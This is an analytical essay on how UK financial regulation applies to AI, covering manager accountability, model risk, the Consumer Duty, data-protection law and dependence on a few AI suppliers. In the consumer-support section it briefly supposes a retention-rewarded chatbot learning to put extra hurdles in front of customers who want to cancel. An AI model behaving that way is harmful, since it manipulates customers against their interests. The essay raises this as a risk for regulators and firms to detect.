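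In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620 over the bank's failed move to a new IT system in 2018. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB managed the risks of relying on its main supplier. The system did not involve AI, but the case is a precedent of sorts because the PRA's criticism would fit the credit model well.

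### Why one check before use is not enough

Much of what the head of lending needed in this case is what banks call model risk management, which means keeping a list of the models a bank relies on, testing them, and limiting the damage when one is wrong. The main UK text on this is the PRA's *SS1/23* (2023), a supervisory statement that took effect on 17 May 2024 and contains the principles Breeden described to MPs. It sets expectations rather than rules, but a bank that ignored it would soon have to explain why to its supervisors.

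The PRA groups its expectations under five principles. A bank should identify its models and rank them by risk, govern them properly, develop and use them carefully, have people independent of the developers validate them, and have ways to reduce the risk when a model falls short. It should also make an appropriate senior manager responsible for the whole framework. The principles cover models bought from suppliers too, so our bank couldn't exclude its credit model just because somebody else had built it.

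When a bank buys in a model, the PRA expects documentation detailed enough for the bank to validate its use of the model (KPMG, 2023). This could be hard to get. A specialist supplier may provide it for a credit model, but a developer of a large language model is less likely to reveal how it trained the model.

The statement covers only UK banks, building societies and large investment firms that have the PRA's permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. According to a guest article for the banking trade body UK Finance, Bank of England officials confirmed that the principles apply to these firms' other models too. But a specialist lender that only the FCA regulates isn't covered, even if it uses the same credit model as a bank that is. Mills recommends that the FCA work with the PRA to improve model risk management for conduct risks and for firms that only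 the FCA regulates. I think this is one of the more useful parts of the review.

Banks traditionally validated a model before using it and then reviewed it at intervals. This works reasonably well for a model that stays the same between reviews. Our credit model passed its original test, but that test did not cover the version installed in March.

A model can also change in steps too small to notice. Some models recalibrate, adjusting themselves to new data as it arrives. Suppose our bank orders a full review whenever the acceptance rate moves by more than two percentage points in a month. If the rate falls by half a point each month, no single change triggers a review, yet after a year the model accepts six fewer people in every hundred. The PRA addressed such models in *PS6/23* (2023), the policy statement that accompanied the principles. As KPMG summarise it, the PRA expects a bank to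 add up the changes over a long enough period to see whether it needs to step in.

A model can get worse even if nobody alters it, because the firm's customers change. A model trained on data from borrowers when interest rates were low may misjudge borrowers when rates are high. This is one form of what the industry calls drift.

Large language models can also give different answers to the same question, so a test can only estimate how often they fail. If a chatbot gives a seriously wrong answer once in every 10,000 conversations, a test of 1,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of missing it. A bank that holds a million conversations a year would still give about 100 customers a seriously wrong answer.

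Mills wants firms to validate their models when they deploy them and then monitor them in use for drift, declining performance and unusual results. This is sensible, though it will be relatively expensive for small firms, which he acknowledges face higher costs for testing and assurance.

### Where Mills expects strain

Mills finds that the regime works effectively up to level 3 on his autonomy spectrum, where the AI recommends and a person decides. He adds that at this level managers may need to make sure staff really challenge the recommendations.

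At level 4, where the AI prepares an action and a person approves it, Mills finds "increasing complexity". Accountability remains clear, but oversight is harder. For example, a member of staff who has to approve 400 AI-prepared decisions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each if she takes no breaks. She will have approved all 400, but she can't have thought much about most of them. Mills writes that the firm has to be clear about what she is supposed to do, what information she gets, when she can intervene and how it records her challenges, and that it won't be enough to say a person is "in the loop".

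Mills identifies level 5 as the point where accountability comes under pressure. The AI acts within limits and people only watch the results, so a manager will probably find it difficult to prove that anyone had meaningful control. Mills still describes accountability as clear at this level, but "harder to exercise".

This is slightly at odds with his text, in which he warns of a possible gap at both level 4 and level 5, where the regulator may be unable to find someone who was in fact responsible for an AI's decision, or that person may be unable to exercise control. He cites a 2021 paper by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, who argue that the "responsibility gap" is several problems. For example, nobody may deserve the blame for a harm, nobody may be able to explain it to the public, or the people who should be preventing it may not see that as their job.

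The two positions are compatible. The Statement of Responsibilities always names someone, so in that sense accountability can't disappear. But to meet the third condition of the legal test, the FCA must also show that this person could reasonably have done something better, which may be difficult when the AI system is fast and opaque.

I'm less sure the spectrum is the right measure here. Our credit model decides on loans without anyone approving them, which looks like level 5, yet it barely registers on Mills's scale if the bank's lending decisions were already automatic. Managers coped with automatic scoring before, largely because they could read the old scorecards and the scorecards seldom changed. The new model is difficult because it is opaque and someone else can alter it, and a manager could face both problems at level 2.

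Mills gives two reasons for thinking that the strain may ease:

Future models may be easier to understand and predict than today's. One approach he describes combines neural networks with explicit rules or logic, which could make it easier to show how a system reached a decision. However, he also expects progress on models that keep learning after release, which he describes as harder to test and audit. The prospect of more transparent models is a rather weak reason for confidence, because firms will choose between the two kinds on price and performance as well as on what suits their senior managers.

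Better assurance tools could also help managers take reasonable steps by checking systems, including suppliers' models, before release and while they run. This seems much more promising because it doesn't depend on developers choosing a particular design. However, a supplier may refuse the access these tools need or change its model between checks.

He also argues for keeping personal liability whatever happens. If firms race each other to adopt AI, some may treat fines as a cost of growth, but a manager who could lose her career is less likely to think that way.

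### Can guidance settle what counts as reasonable?

No firm told Mills that the accountability model should change, but many were working out how they would comply as they automated more. Respondents wanted the FCA to clarify what counts as reasonable steps. The Bank of England's *FS2/23* (2023) reports that respondents to the 2022 discussion paper also thought existing governance and the Senior Managers Regime were sufficient for AI, though they saw room to strengthen or clarify how firms manage AI models.

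These views are compatible, since a manager can accept that she should answer for her area and still want to know what the regulator will expect to find in her files. Lawyers have also pressed for this clarity. In January 2026, *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers* (Davidson, 2026) reported calls for the FCA to fill gaps that could leave managers liable for AI failings. The Treasury Committee wanted guidance by the end of the year on the level of assurance expected of managers.

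Addleshaw Goddard infers from past cases that managers should consider carefully what a tool is for, understand what it depends on, test it, approve it with care and monitor how it performs. The FCA could make this more definite in guidance. It could say, for instance, that a manager should know about every material update before it goes live and be able to turn the system off. It could also say how large a sample of decisions needs to be.

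The FCA's first attempt, a set of examples of good and poor practice published in October 2026, doesn't seem to have gone that far. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, thought it did little to clarify what the regulator expects, according to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026). In November the FCA reminded firms using agentic AI that their obligations stay with the business and its senior managers, as Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reported. The FCA thus confirmed who is responsible, which few people had doubted, but not what they have to do.

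Some cases will be hard however good the guidance is. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard imagines a manager who approves an AI tool after a successful pilot, knowing that it may sometimes behave unexpectedly and that nobody can fully prevent this. Customers get their decisions in two days instead of a month. In 95% of cases the result is the same as before, but in the other 5% the tool fails badly and seriously harms customers. The firm sees strong arguments that the manager isn't personally culpable, but considers the question arguable under the present regime.

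I would also want to know how many customers the tool served, since 5% of 100,000 is 5,000 people, and what she did in the first month. The duty covers breaches that continue as well as breaches that begin, so a decision that was reasonable at launch gives her little protection once complaints arrive. Guidance could require her to set in advance the failure rate at which she would stop using the tool. The FCA would find it much harder to set that rate for every product, because a 5% failure rate has different consequences for a budgeting tool than for a pension transfer.

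Addleshaw Goddard doubt that detailed due diligence is realistic for some proprietary tools. I think a manager can still fairly be accountable for a system nobody can inspect, because the law judges the steps she took, and most of the useful steps don't require seeing inside it. She can't see how an underwriter thinks either, but she can check a sample of his decisions, limit the size of the loans he approves and take him off the job. She can do the same with a model, though she needs to check it sooner and more often than she would check a person, because a faulty update affects everyone who applies that day, while one underwriter's bad habits affect only the few applicants he sees.

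If she can't test its results, limit what it does or stop it in time, then choosing to use it was probably unreasonable, and the FCA can hold her to account for that choice. The harder case is a system that she tested properly and monitored well, but that still caused harm nobody could have foreseen. Then the third condition fails and no individual is liable. The firm may still have to pay a fine or compensate its customers, so customers needn't lose out, but the personal deterrent that Mills values won't have worked.

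## What does a firm using AI owe its customers?

A firm has duties to its customers even when no manager is personally liable for what an AI system did. Most of these duties come from the Consumer Duty, which the FCA's *FG22/5 Final non-Handbook Guidance for firms on the Consumer Duty* (2022) describes as the standard of care that firms should give retail customers.

### How the Duty works

At the top is a single principle, number 12 in the FCA's list of Principles for Businesses: a firm must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Three "cross-cutting" rules explain what this means in everything a firm does. It must:

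- act in good faith towards its customers;
- avoid causing them foreseeable harm;
- enable and support them to pursue their financial objectives.

Below these are more detailed rules on four outcomes: products and services, price and value, consumer understanding, and consumer support.

The cross-cutting rules fit AI quite naturally. The FCA's 2024 AI Update says a firm might not be acting in good faith if its AI embeds or amplifies bias, so that some groups of customers do worse, and the firm can't objectively justify the difference. Whether harm is foreseeable depends on what the firm knew or should have known. If an insurer's own tests show that its chatbot misstates the flood exclusion in one conversation out of 200, the insurer can foresee the harm, and it would struggle to defend releasing the chatbot unchanged.

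The rule on financial objectives matters most when AI acts for the customer. An agent that locks a saver's money away for two years to get the highest rate has served her badly if she needs the money in the spring. Mills warns that an agent with poor information about someone's goals will "pursue the wrong objective competently".

The FCA judges all this by what is reasonable, comparing the firm with a prudent firm that carries on the same activity for the same product and understands its customers' needs. It compares a home insurer with other home insurers, for example, rather than with other firms using the same model, so an insurer can't lower the standard by choosing a system that is hard to explain.

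The Duty also protects people who are not yet customers, including some whom a firm turns down. A bank that uses an automated system to refuse a loan must consider the Duty when deciding how to communicate the refusal and what help to offer. Where several authorised firms are involved in a product, each is responsible in proportion to its real influence over the outcome, regardless of their contracts. The FCA doesn't count merely providing IT systems as a material influence, so a software company that only supplies a model to an insurer is unlikely to share the insurer's responsibility.

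Customers can't sue a firm for breaching the Duty. They can complain to the firm and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free to use and can order compensation. The FCA can also make the firm pay redress to everyone affected.

### Products, explanations and support

Suppose a home insurer uses AI to help design its policies, explain them to customers and handle their claims.

The products and services outcome requires the insurer to decide whom a policy is for, design it to meet their needs and check later that it does. AI could make the design worse in a way that is easy to miss. For example, customers who speak little English may have made few claims for accidental damage because they found the claims process difficult. A model trained on those claims could predict that they don't need the cover. Mills is concerned about historic bias of this kind, which can leave a product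 suitable on average but poor for a particular group. The insurer would want to keep its definition of the target market, its test results for different groups, and a comparison after launch of the target market with the people who bought the policy.

Firms have to support consumer understanding by communicating so that customers can make effective, timely and properly informed decisions. An insurer can test a leaflet by showing it to a few hundred people and asking them questions. A chatbot in effect writes a new leaflet for each customer, so there is no single text to test, but the insurer can still test what customers understand. If 90% of people who read the old leaflet know afterwards whether their policy covers a burst pipe, and only 70% of those who asked the chatbot do, something is wrong even if everything it wrote was accurate.

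Comprehension test results, staff checks on a sample of transcripts, and a record of which model version gave each answer would be better evidence than asking customers whether they found the explanation clear. In the survey for the Mills Review, 75% of AI users trusted AI to explain things clearly, but only 23% trusted it to avoid misleading information. Mills also places about a quarter of consumers in groups that are less aware of AI's limitations, and these people may be the most likely to say they understood.

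Consumer support covers what happens after the sale. Firms should help customers use what they have bought, without unreasonable barriers. The FCA suggests that a firm ask whether it does the same things faster or better when the firm benefits. This is a good test for a chatbot. If an insurer's chatbot can sell a policy in four minutes but takes three conversations to cancel one, the insurer should be able to explain why.

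The insurer may not have planned the difference. If it rewards a system for keeping customers, the system could learn which people give up when asked an extra question, and then ask them one. Mills calls this deceptive design, and thinks AI could adapt it to each person in real time, making it harder to detect than a badly designed web page that everyone sees. He also expects that complex or sensitive cases may still need a human. The useful records are how long customers take to buy, claim, complain and cancel, how many give up at each stage, and how often the chatbot hands a customer to a member of staff.

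### Two customers and one risk

The price and value outcome requires the price to be reasonable compared with the benefits a customer can expect. For most home and motor insurance, older FCA rules on insurance products contain much the same test, and an insurer that meets those rules doesn't have to meet a separate one under the Duty.

Firms may charge customers different prices. A house on a flood plain costs more to insure, and its owner can expect to get more back in claims. Different prices are harder to justify when customers cost the same to cover.

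In this illustrative example, Anne and Bill are new customers who want the same policy for similar houses on the same street. The insurer expects each to cost it £180 a year in claims and £60 in expenses, or £240 in total. Its pricing model estimates how likely each customer is to buy at a given price. For each customer, it then picks whichever of two prices has the higher expected profit, which is the profit on the policy multiplied by the chance of a sale.

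| | Anne | Bill |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost to the insurer | £240 | £240 |
| Chance of buying at £270 | 40% | 60% |
| Chance of buying at £390 | 5% | 50% |
| Expected profit at £270 | £12 | £18 |
| Expected profit at £390 | £7.50 | £75 |
| Price quoted | £270 | £390 |

Bill pays £120 more than Anne because he is less likely to shop around. Perhaps he is 78, and the model's estimate reflects the fact that he looked at only one quote and accepted the standard options. Someone at the insurer decided that the model should maximise expected profit, and given these estimates £390 was the price that did so, although nobody there decided to charge older people more.

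Mills calls it "extraction" when customers pay more without receiving additional value. He contrasts this with benign personalisation, and thinks AI will make the two harder to tell apart.

The same two prices could be acceptable for other reasons. Bill's policy might include emergency repairs, which would cost the insurer more and be worth something to him. Or £390 might be the ordinary price and reasonable for the cover, with Anne getting an advertised £120 introductory discount that Bill could also have had. The fair value test compares Bill's price with Bill's benefits, so Anne's lower price doesn't by itself show that his is unfair.

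It is still a strong reason to look, though. Anne pays £270 and on average gets back £180 in claims, or 67p in the pound, while Bill gets back 46p. The rules don't set a minimum. But an insurer that can explain the gap only by Bill's reluctance to shop around is in a weak position, particularly since the FCA tells firms not to exploit customers' behavioural biases or lack of knowledge.

To answer the question, the insurer needs the prices and a record of what the model was set to maximise, which facts about Bill it used, and how much of each price was cost and how much was profit. The insurer also has to decide which customers to compare. Firms normally assess value for groups of customers, but a model that sets a price for each person leaves no obvious groups. The insurer could sort customers by the profit it makes on them and see who is in the top tenth. If most of them are over 75, it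 has found a pattern that the average profit would not have shown.

The FCA has sometimes used a specific rule, rather than a broad duty, to deal with unfair prices. Since January 2022 it has barred home and motor insurers from quoting a renewing customer more than they would charge an equivalent new customer. If Bill were renewing and the insurer would have quoted him £270 as a new customer, the quote of £390 would break that rule, and nobody would need to debate its value. The rule is easy to check, but it compares renewals with new business, so it doesn't help when a model treats two new customers differently. Mills cites the FCA's evaluation of these pricing measures, but only for their possible effect on product quality. He doesn't consider whether personalised pricing might need a similar rule, which seems a real omission.

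Accurate pricing can also hurt customers. Suppose the model works out from detailed data that a third customer, Carol, will cost £900 a year, and quotes her £930. The insurer makes the same £30 as it does on Anne, so it isn't exploiting Carol, but she may be unable to afford the policy. Insurers used to know less about each house, so customers like Anne paid part of the cost of insuring customers like Carol. Mills reports the concern that AI could weaken this sharing of costs, and accepts that it raises wider questions about fairness in essential services. The Duty gives Carol little help, because £930 is probably fair value. Whether other customers should subsidise her is a political question that an insurer can't settle by testing its model.

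### Consent given once, decisions made all year

Mills thinks the Duty works well at levels 1 to 3 of his autonomy spectrum, although at level 3 personalisation starts to raise questions about fair value and suitability for different groups. At level 4 it becomes harder to show that a customer understood and agreed to what she approved. The Duty comes under pressure at level 5, where she only observes, because her understanding is uncertain, outcomes may be hard to demonstrate, and the existing model of consent may not be enough.

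This is convincing for consent but less so for prices. Bill compared, chose and paid for his policy himself, so his side of the purchase was at level 1 at most, but he was still overcharged. The spectrum shows only how much a person hands over to AI, so it doesn't capture what the firm has told its AI to maximise.

Consent fits badly with level 5. A customer normally sees the price and terms of a particular transaction before agreeing to it, but the saver at level 5 agrees to something much vaguer. Suppose that in January she tells her agent to find the best rate, leave £2,000 in her current account and use only UK banks. If the agent checks the market every hour, it makes 8,760 decisions in a year, most of them to do nothing.

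By June she may have lost her job and want more cash within reach. A bank may have launched a type of account that didn't exist when she gave her instructions. Or the agent may have moved money to a bank where she already has savings, taking her total there above the amount the deposit compensation scheme protects. The agent's decisions in these cases would be within the limits she set, but it would be odd to say she had meaningfully agreed to them, since she could not have had them in mind.

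The firm could ask her to approve every transfer, but that takes her back to level 4, where she could approve them without checking. It may be better for her to give permission that expires, with tighter limits on large or irreversible steps, and for the firm to ask her again when her circumstances change. In his annex on agents, Mills writes that the issue becomes whether each action falls within "a valid, live and properly scoped delegation of authority". Consent under Open Banking, the system for sharing bank data with other providers, already has limits on time and scope, and the customer can withdraw it. But Mills thinks this consent still can't accommodate an agent that acts over days or weeks, because it relies on a person clicking to approve.

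Harm can also build up before a customer notices. Suppose a firm's savings agent misreads a fee and picks slightly worse accounts for 50,000 customers, costing each 40p a week. After six months each customer has lost £10.40, a total of £520,000. Few will complain, because their balances are still rising. To spot the loss, they would have to work out what another account would have paid, which is the job they gave the agent.

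The firm therefore can't rely on complaints as its alarm. It would have to compare the agent's results with a simple alternative, such as leaving the money in the best easy-access account available in January, and do so across all its customers. The FCA already expects firms to monitor the outcomes customers get in practice and act on what they find, so no new rule is necessary for this. The firm would also need a log of each action, the instructions in force at the time and the information the agent used. Mills points out that a customer can challenge a decision only if she can tell that something has gone wrong, the firm can show what happened and why, and she has a clear route to complain. (If a company that the FCA doesn't regulate supplies the agent, the Duty doesn't bind that company at all.)

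Respondents to the review asked for a clearer interpretation of the Duty on how to show good outcomes when every customer's journey is different and keeps changing, and on how to keep consent meaningful when a system acts continuously. Mills suggests that any future review of the FCA's guidance on vulnerable customers should consider AI.

These are fair requests. In May 2026, the FCA listed ten sets of good and poor practice on the Duty, covering subjects such as price and value, consumer support and the design of online journeys. None was specifically about AI. Much of the material on online journeys probably applies to chatbots, but it is harder to see how a firm could use it to decide how often a customer should renew an agent's instructions.

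### Equality and data-protection law

Firms must also obey laws that apply beyond finance, and the FCA says the Duty doesn't replace these. Mills discusses bias at some length, including data that stands in for a protected characteristic such as race. But he bases his finding that the framework is sound on the FCA's own regimes, not on equality or data-protection law.

In Great Britain, the Equality Act 2010 prohibits discrimination in services to the public; Northern Ireland has its own legislation. An insurer that charged people more because of their race would be discriminating directly. AI is more likely to cause indirect discrimination, where a practice applies to everyone but puts people who share a protected characteristic, such as race, at a particular disadvantage. The firm can defend such a practice only by showing that it is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim.

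Suppose the insurer's model has no data on ethnicity but adds more profit in certain postcodes, where most residents belong to ethnic minorities. The insurer may be able to justify a higher price if burglaries are more common there, but a higher price would be much harder to justify if the only reason for it is that residents compare fewer quotes.

The Act would help Bill less, because it has a broad exception for age in financial services. His best argument is under the Consumer Duty. The FCA expects firms to be able to identify when any group of customers gets systematically poorer outcomes, including groups who share a protected characteristic, and it treats such outcomes as a possible sign that the firm is breaching the Duty or breaking the law. In practice this expectation may matter more than the right to sue, because the insurer has every customer's quote, while a customer sees only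 her own and cannot know that people across the city pay less.

Data-protection law gives individuals rights over some automated decisions, but Parliament has recently relaxed it. From 5 February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the main data-protection regulation, with new Articles 22A to 22D. According to Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the old article generally prohibited wholly automated decisions that had legal or significant effects, with narrow exceptions, while the new ones are more permissive and rely on safeguards. Stricter rules still apply to decisions that use sensitive "special category" data, as Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* notes. Such data includes health information, so these rules matter for travel and life insurance.

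The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data-protection regulator, explains the new articles in its draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). The guidance says they apply when a decision is made without meaningful human involvement and has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. The firm must then give the person information about the decision, let them make representations, provide human intervention and let them contest the result.

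An automatic loan refusal is a fairly clear case. The applicant can ask for a person to review the decision, though she has no right to a different answer. The firm can't necessarily avoid these duties by having an employee click "approve", because the human involvement has to be meaningful, and someone who gets through 400 cases a day may not meet that standard.

The rights suit a single important decision about one person, so they fit the harder cases in this section less well. It is doubtful that a quote £120 too high has a significant effect in the legal sense. Each of a savings agent's decisions may be too small to count, even when together they cost a customer a lot. For a long run of small decisions, the Consumer Duty is probably the stronger protection.

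The ICO published its draft guidance on 31 March 2026 and was due to close the consultation on 29 May, according to Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance*. Under regulations in force since 12 May, the Information Commissioner must also prepare a code of practice on personal data in AI and automated decisions, as Digital Watch reported in *Data Protection Act regulations bring AI code requirement into force*. The code will contain good-practice guidance for organisations in every sector, so banks and insurers will get a statutory code about AI from the ICO rather than the FCA.

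## Do the resilience rules cover dependence on a few AI suppliers?

The operational resilience rules are meant for disruptions such as the failure of an AI system that a bank rents, which can harm customers even if the bank normally treats them well. The rules deal fairly well with one firm's dependence on a supplier, but much less well with many firms' dependence on the same one. HM Treasury can place important suppliers under direct oversight. By early December 2026 it had chosen nine, none of them a specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

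This dependence is growing. In the 2026 Bank of England and FCA survey, outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms rated as highly material, up from 35% in 2024 (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). These made up only about 7% of all the AI systems in the survey, but their failure would matter most.

### How a firm prepares for disruption

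The resilience rules apply to banks, insurers, payment firms and the largest of the other firms that the FCA regulates, so they don't cover a small mortgage broker. One example of how the rules work is a bank's fraud line, where customers report payments they didn't make and an AI system takes most of the reports.

The bank first identifies its important business services, which Mills describes as those whose disruption could cause intolerable harm to consumers or threaten market integrity. Unlike the tool that drafts the bank's job adverts, the fraud line qualifies, because a thief can empty an account while the customer waits.

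For each of these services, the bank then sets an impact tolerance, which is the longest disruption it can allow before the harm becomes intolerable. Suppose it chooses 24 hours for the fraud line. That figure depends on what customers can bear, even if the IT department expects repairs to take longer. The bank also has to assume the disruption happens, so it can't argue that its supplier has never failed.

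Next, the bank maps the people, systems and suppliers that the service needs. One company may sell the bank its AI fraud assistant, another may have developed the model inside it, and a third may own the computers that run the model. If the bank looks only at the company it pays, it may not notice that its back-up assistant uses the same model.

Finally, the bank tests whether it could stay within its tolerance in severe but plausible scenarios, and fixes any weaknesses it finds. Firms have some help with this. Breeden told MPs that the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, in which the authorities and the industry work together, had an AI taskforce. The taskforce had published two scenarios in which attackers use new AI tools, along with a model for dividing security responsibilities between AI suppliers and financial firms.

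### What the Treasury and the regulators can do about a supplier

A bank can ask its supplier for a recovery plan, but a large AI developer may refuse. The critical third party regime gives the regulators more leverage. Parliament created the regime in 2023 and the regulators' rules took effect on 1 January 2025, but the rules apply only to suppliers the Treasury has designated, according to MoFo's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* (2026).

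The legal test is whether failure or disruption of the supplier's services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury must consider how much firms' essential activities depend on those services, and how many and what types of firms use them. A huge technology company might not meet this test if banks use it only for minor tasks.

The process usually begins with a recommendation from one of the regulators and takes about six months, according to Linklaters' *UK lays out six-month process to choose critical third parties*. The Treasury consults the supplier and the regulators but makes the decision itself.

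Once a supplier is designated, the FCA, the PRA and the Bank can set and enforce rules for it, demand information and carry out investigations (HM Treasury, 2024). The supplier must manage the risks to its critical services and keep the regulators and its customers informed during a major incident, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). Regulators could therefore ask a designated AI developer how it would restore a failed model and which banks would lose access to it. They oversee only the company's services that matter to the financial system.

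Rachel Blake, the City minister, wrote that designating a supplier "does not diminish the responsibilities of regulated firms", in a letter reproduced in Beyond The Vote's *Correspondence from Economic Secretary to the Treasury on Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026). This makes sense because a bank chooses its suppliers and knows how long its customers can wait. If designation shifted the responsibility, banks would also have a reason to move to designated suppliers and drop their back-up plans, which would make the concentration worse. The law firm Lewis Silkin, in *UK designates first technology providers under the Critical Third Parties regime* (2026), advises firms to keep testing their response to disruption and to check that their contracts and exit arrangements are still adequate.

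### Nine suppliers, but no specialist AI developer

The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026, a week after Mills reported. They covered European or UK subsidiaries of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, as Wraight (2026) reported in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*. BlackRock runs an investment management platform that other institutions use, and Form3 processes payments.

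Google and Microsoft also develop AI, and banks can rent other companies' models through the big cloud services, so the regime covers part of the AI supply chain. If a bank uses Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's cloud, the regime lets regulators examine the resilience of Amazon's service but not Anthropic's.

The Treasury Committee wanted the major AI and cloud providers designated by the end of 2026, but a few weeks before that deadline only the cloud providers had been designated. Starting with them was reasonable. In the 2024 survey, the three largest suppliers accounted for 73% of cloud services but only 44% of models, according to Central Banking's *AI is a double-edged sword for cyber security*. A cloud failure could also take down many AI systems at once. But the survey figures are two years old, and firms now rely more on outside AI.

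The law does not prevent the Treasury from designating an AI developer. Breeden confirmed that a supplier of AI services could be designated if its failure would threaten financial stability. In July, two government-appointed advisers on AI in finance suggested considering financial regulation for important AI suppliers, according to a Chinese news summary, 中财网's *英国银行拿不到顶级AI安全模型 政府顾问紧急敲响警钟* (2026).

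The Treasury expects the number of designations to stay small. The regulators have asked for views by 19 January 2027 on how to recover the cost of overseeing designated providers, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026).

### An illustrative outage at three banks

In a hypothetical case, three banks use the same developer's model on their fraud lines. Each bank receives 10,000 reports a day. The model handles 8,000 and staff handle 2,000. All three banks have set a 24-hour tolerance for disruption. At 9am on a Monday the model stops responding, and the developer restores it 36 hours later, at 9pm on Tuesday.

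Bank A plans to move staff from other teams, which raises its capacity from 2,000 to 5,000 reports a day. Banks B and C each plan to switch to the same second developer, which has room for an extra 10,000 reports a day. Each tested the switch in the spring and moved its 8,000 reports without difficulty. Now both switch at once and need room for 16,000, which is 6,000 more than the developer can take.

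| | What the plan fixes | What it can't fix |
|---|---|---|
| Bank A: extra staff | 3,000 more reports a day | 5,000 customers a day still can't get through |
| Banks B and C: second developer | 10,000 reports a day between them | 6,000 customers a day still can't get through |

Over the 36 hours, 16,500 customers of the three banks fail to report a fraud, and every bank exceeds its tolerance. The tests at B and C were accurate, but neither bank could have known from its own test that the other had the same plan.

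Bank B could pay the second developer to reserve room for all 8,000 of its reports, but that would leave C with room for only 2,000, and the total shortfall would still be 6,000 a day. The banks would do better to reduce their need for any model. For example, they could add a button to their apps that freezes an account, or send reports of the largest losses to staff first.

Regulators could have spotted the overlap by comparing the banks' plans. If the first developer were a designated supplier, regulators could also require it to tell the banks promptly how serious the fault was, so that Bank A could call in its extra staff on Monday morning. But they couldn't guarantee the model would be back within 24 hours.

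A similar failure happened in October 2025, when an outage at Amazon Web Services disrupted online banking at Lloyds and Halifax, among many other services. An AI supplier can also become unavailable without a technical fault. In June 2026 the US government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models on security grounds, and Downing Street lobbied for an exemption, according to Ingham (2026), in *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump*. Koopman (2026) reported in *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* that White House officials put the chance of an exemption at zero.

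The models were unavailable for 19 days, from 12 June to 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). That is far longer than the tolerance in the example. The ban covered only the most advanced models, so a bank that used one could probably have moved to an older version. But banks can no longer dismiss losing a foreign model for several weeks as implausible. Designating Anthropic wouldn't have helped much either, because UK regulators can't exempt an American company from American export controls.

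### Risks that no single firm can see

Mills lists the failure of a shared model as one of three system-wide risks (page 82). He counts outages, security breaches and declining model performance as failures. Declining performance may be the hardest to deal with, because the model keeps producing answers and nothing alerts firms to the problem.

He also warns of correlated behaviour, in which firms with similar models make similar decisions. Suppose three lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of sound applicants. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three refuse one sound applicant in 1,000. If they use the same model on the same data, they refuse the same people, and one sound applicant in ten can't borrow from any lender in the group. Each lender's error rate is 10% in both cases, so its own tests wouldn't reveal the difference.

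The resilience rules do little about this, because no service has stopped. The test for designating a supplier also depends on failure or disruption, so it poorly suits a model that runs without interruption but makes the same mistake everywhere. In practice, lenders use different data and adapt their models, so the overlap should be smaller than in the example. Mills is also concerned that similar models could amplify price movements in markets. Breeden says the Bank's Financial Policy Committee has asked for further work on AI agents in payments and financial markets.

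The remaining risk is that regulators can't see how concentrated the supply of AI has become until something fails. Firms told Mills that they depended on a core group of US models and a handful of large cloud companies. The survey by the Bank and the FCA adds some detail, but it is voluntary and takes place only every two years. In the 2026 survey, 40% of respondents were seriously concerned about their dependence on critical suppliers, and 63% expected to be within three years, according to Wraight.

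### Strain from the first level

In his chart, Mills marks operational resilience as facing "increasing complexity" even at level 1 of the autonomy spectrum, where a person uses AI as a simple tool. He rates all the other regimes as still operating effectively at that level. By level 3 he thinks firms' own precautions may not be enough. He marks level 4 as a pressure point, and at level 5 he thinks the whole system could fail.

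The early start makes sense because concentration depends mainly on how many firms share a supplier. If staff at 500 firms use the same model to look up answers for customers, all 500 lose it in the same outage, even if the model does little on its own. The loss is worse when the model does more on its own, because fewer staff will remember how to do the work.

This qualifies the finding that existing rules are sound. UK firms' caution about AI autonomy is reassuring for the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime, but it doesn't protect them from a shared outage. Mills argues that these are risks to the "ecosystem" and that the existing regimes "continue to function as designed". That fairly describes each firm's duties, but the framework as a whole is also supposed to protect the financial system. On page 97, Mills suggests that the FCA ask the government for stronger powers under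 the critical third party regime.

His second recommendation is mainly about getting authorities to work together, because the UK has no dedicated AI regulator. He divides the domestic work into three areas:

- For risks within financial services, the FCA, the PRA and the Bank would build on their existing forums and consider more formal ways of looking at risks across the sector.
- For fraud, financial crime and cyber attacks, public bodies and companies would share warnings earlier, and the FCA would build a closer relationship with the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models.
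- For consumer, data and competition risks, the FCA would work more closely with the data-protection, competition and communications regulators.

He wants more cooperation abroad as well, since a fault at an American developer could reach several countries within minutes.

The most concrete proposal is a framework for responding to AI incidents that affect many firms. The authorities already have a general plan for major disruptions. Mills suggests adding AI protocols that set out when to escalate an incident, who does what and how they communicate. He also suggests testing the protocols in exercises. In the three-bank example, such protocols could have brought the second developer and both banks together on Monday morning to decide which customers to help first.

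Coordination would be cheap, and Mills thinks the authorities can mostly do it through existing arrangements. But it can only share out the spare capacity that exists. Adding more would cost money, and Mills doesn't say whether the banks or the developers should pay for it, or whether it should be added at all.

### The response to Mythos

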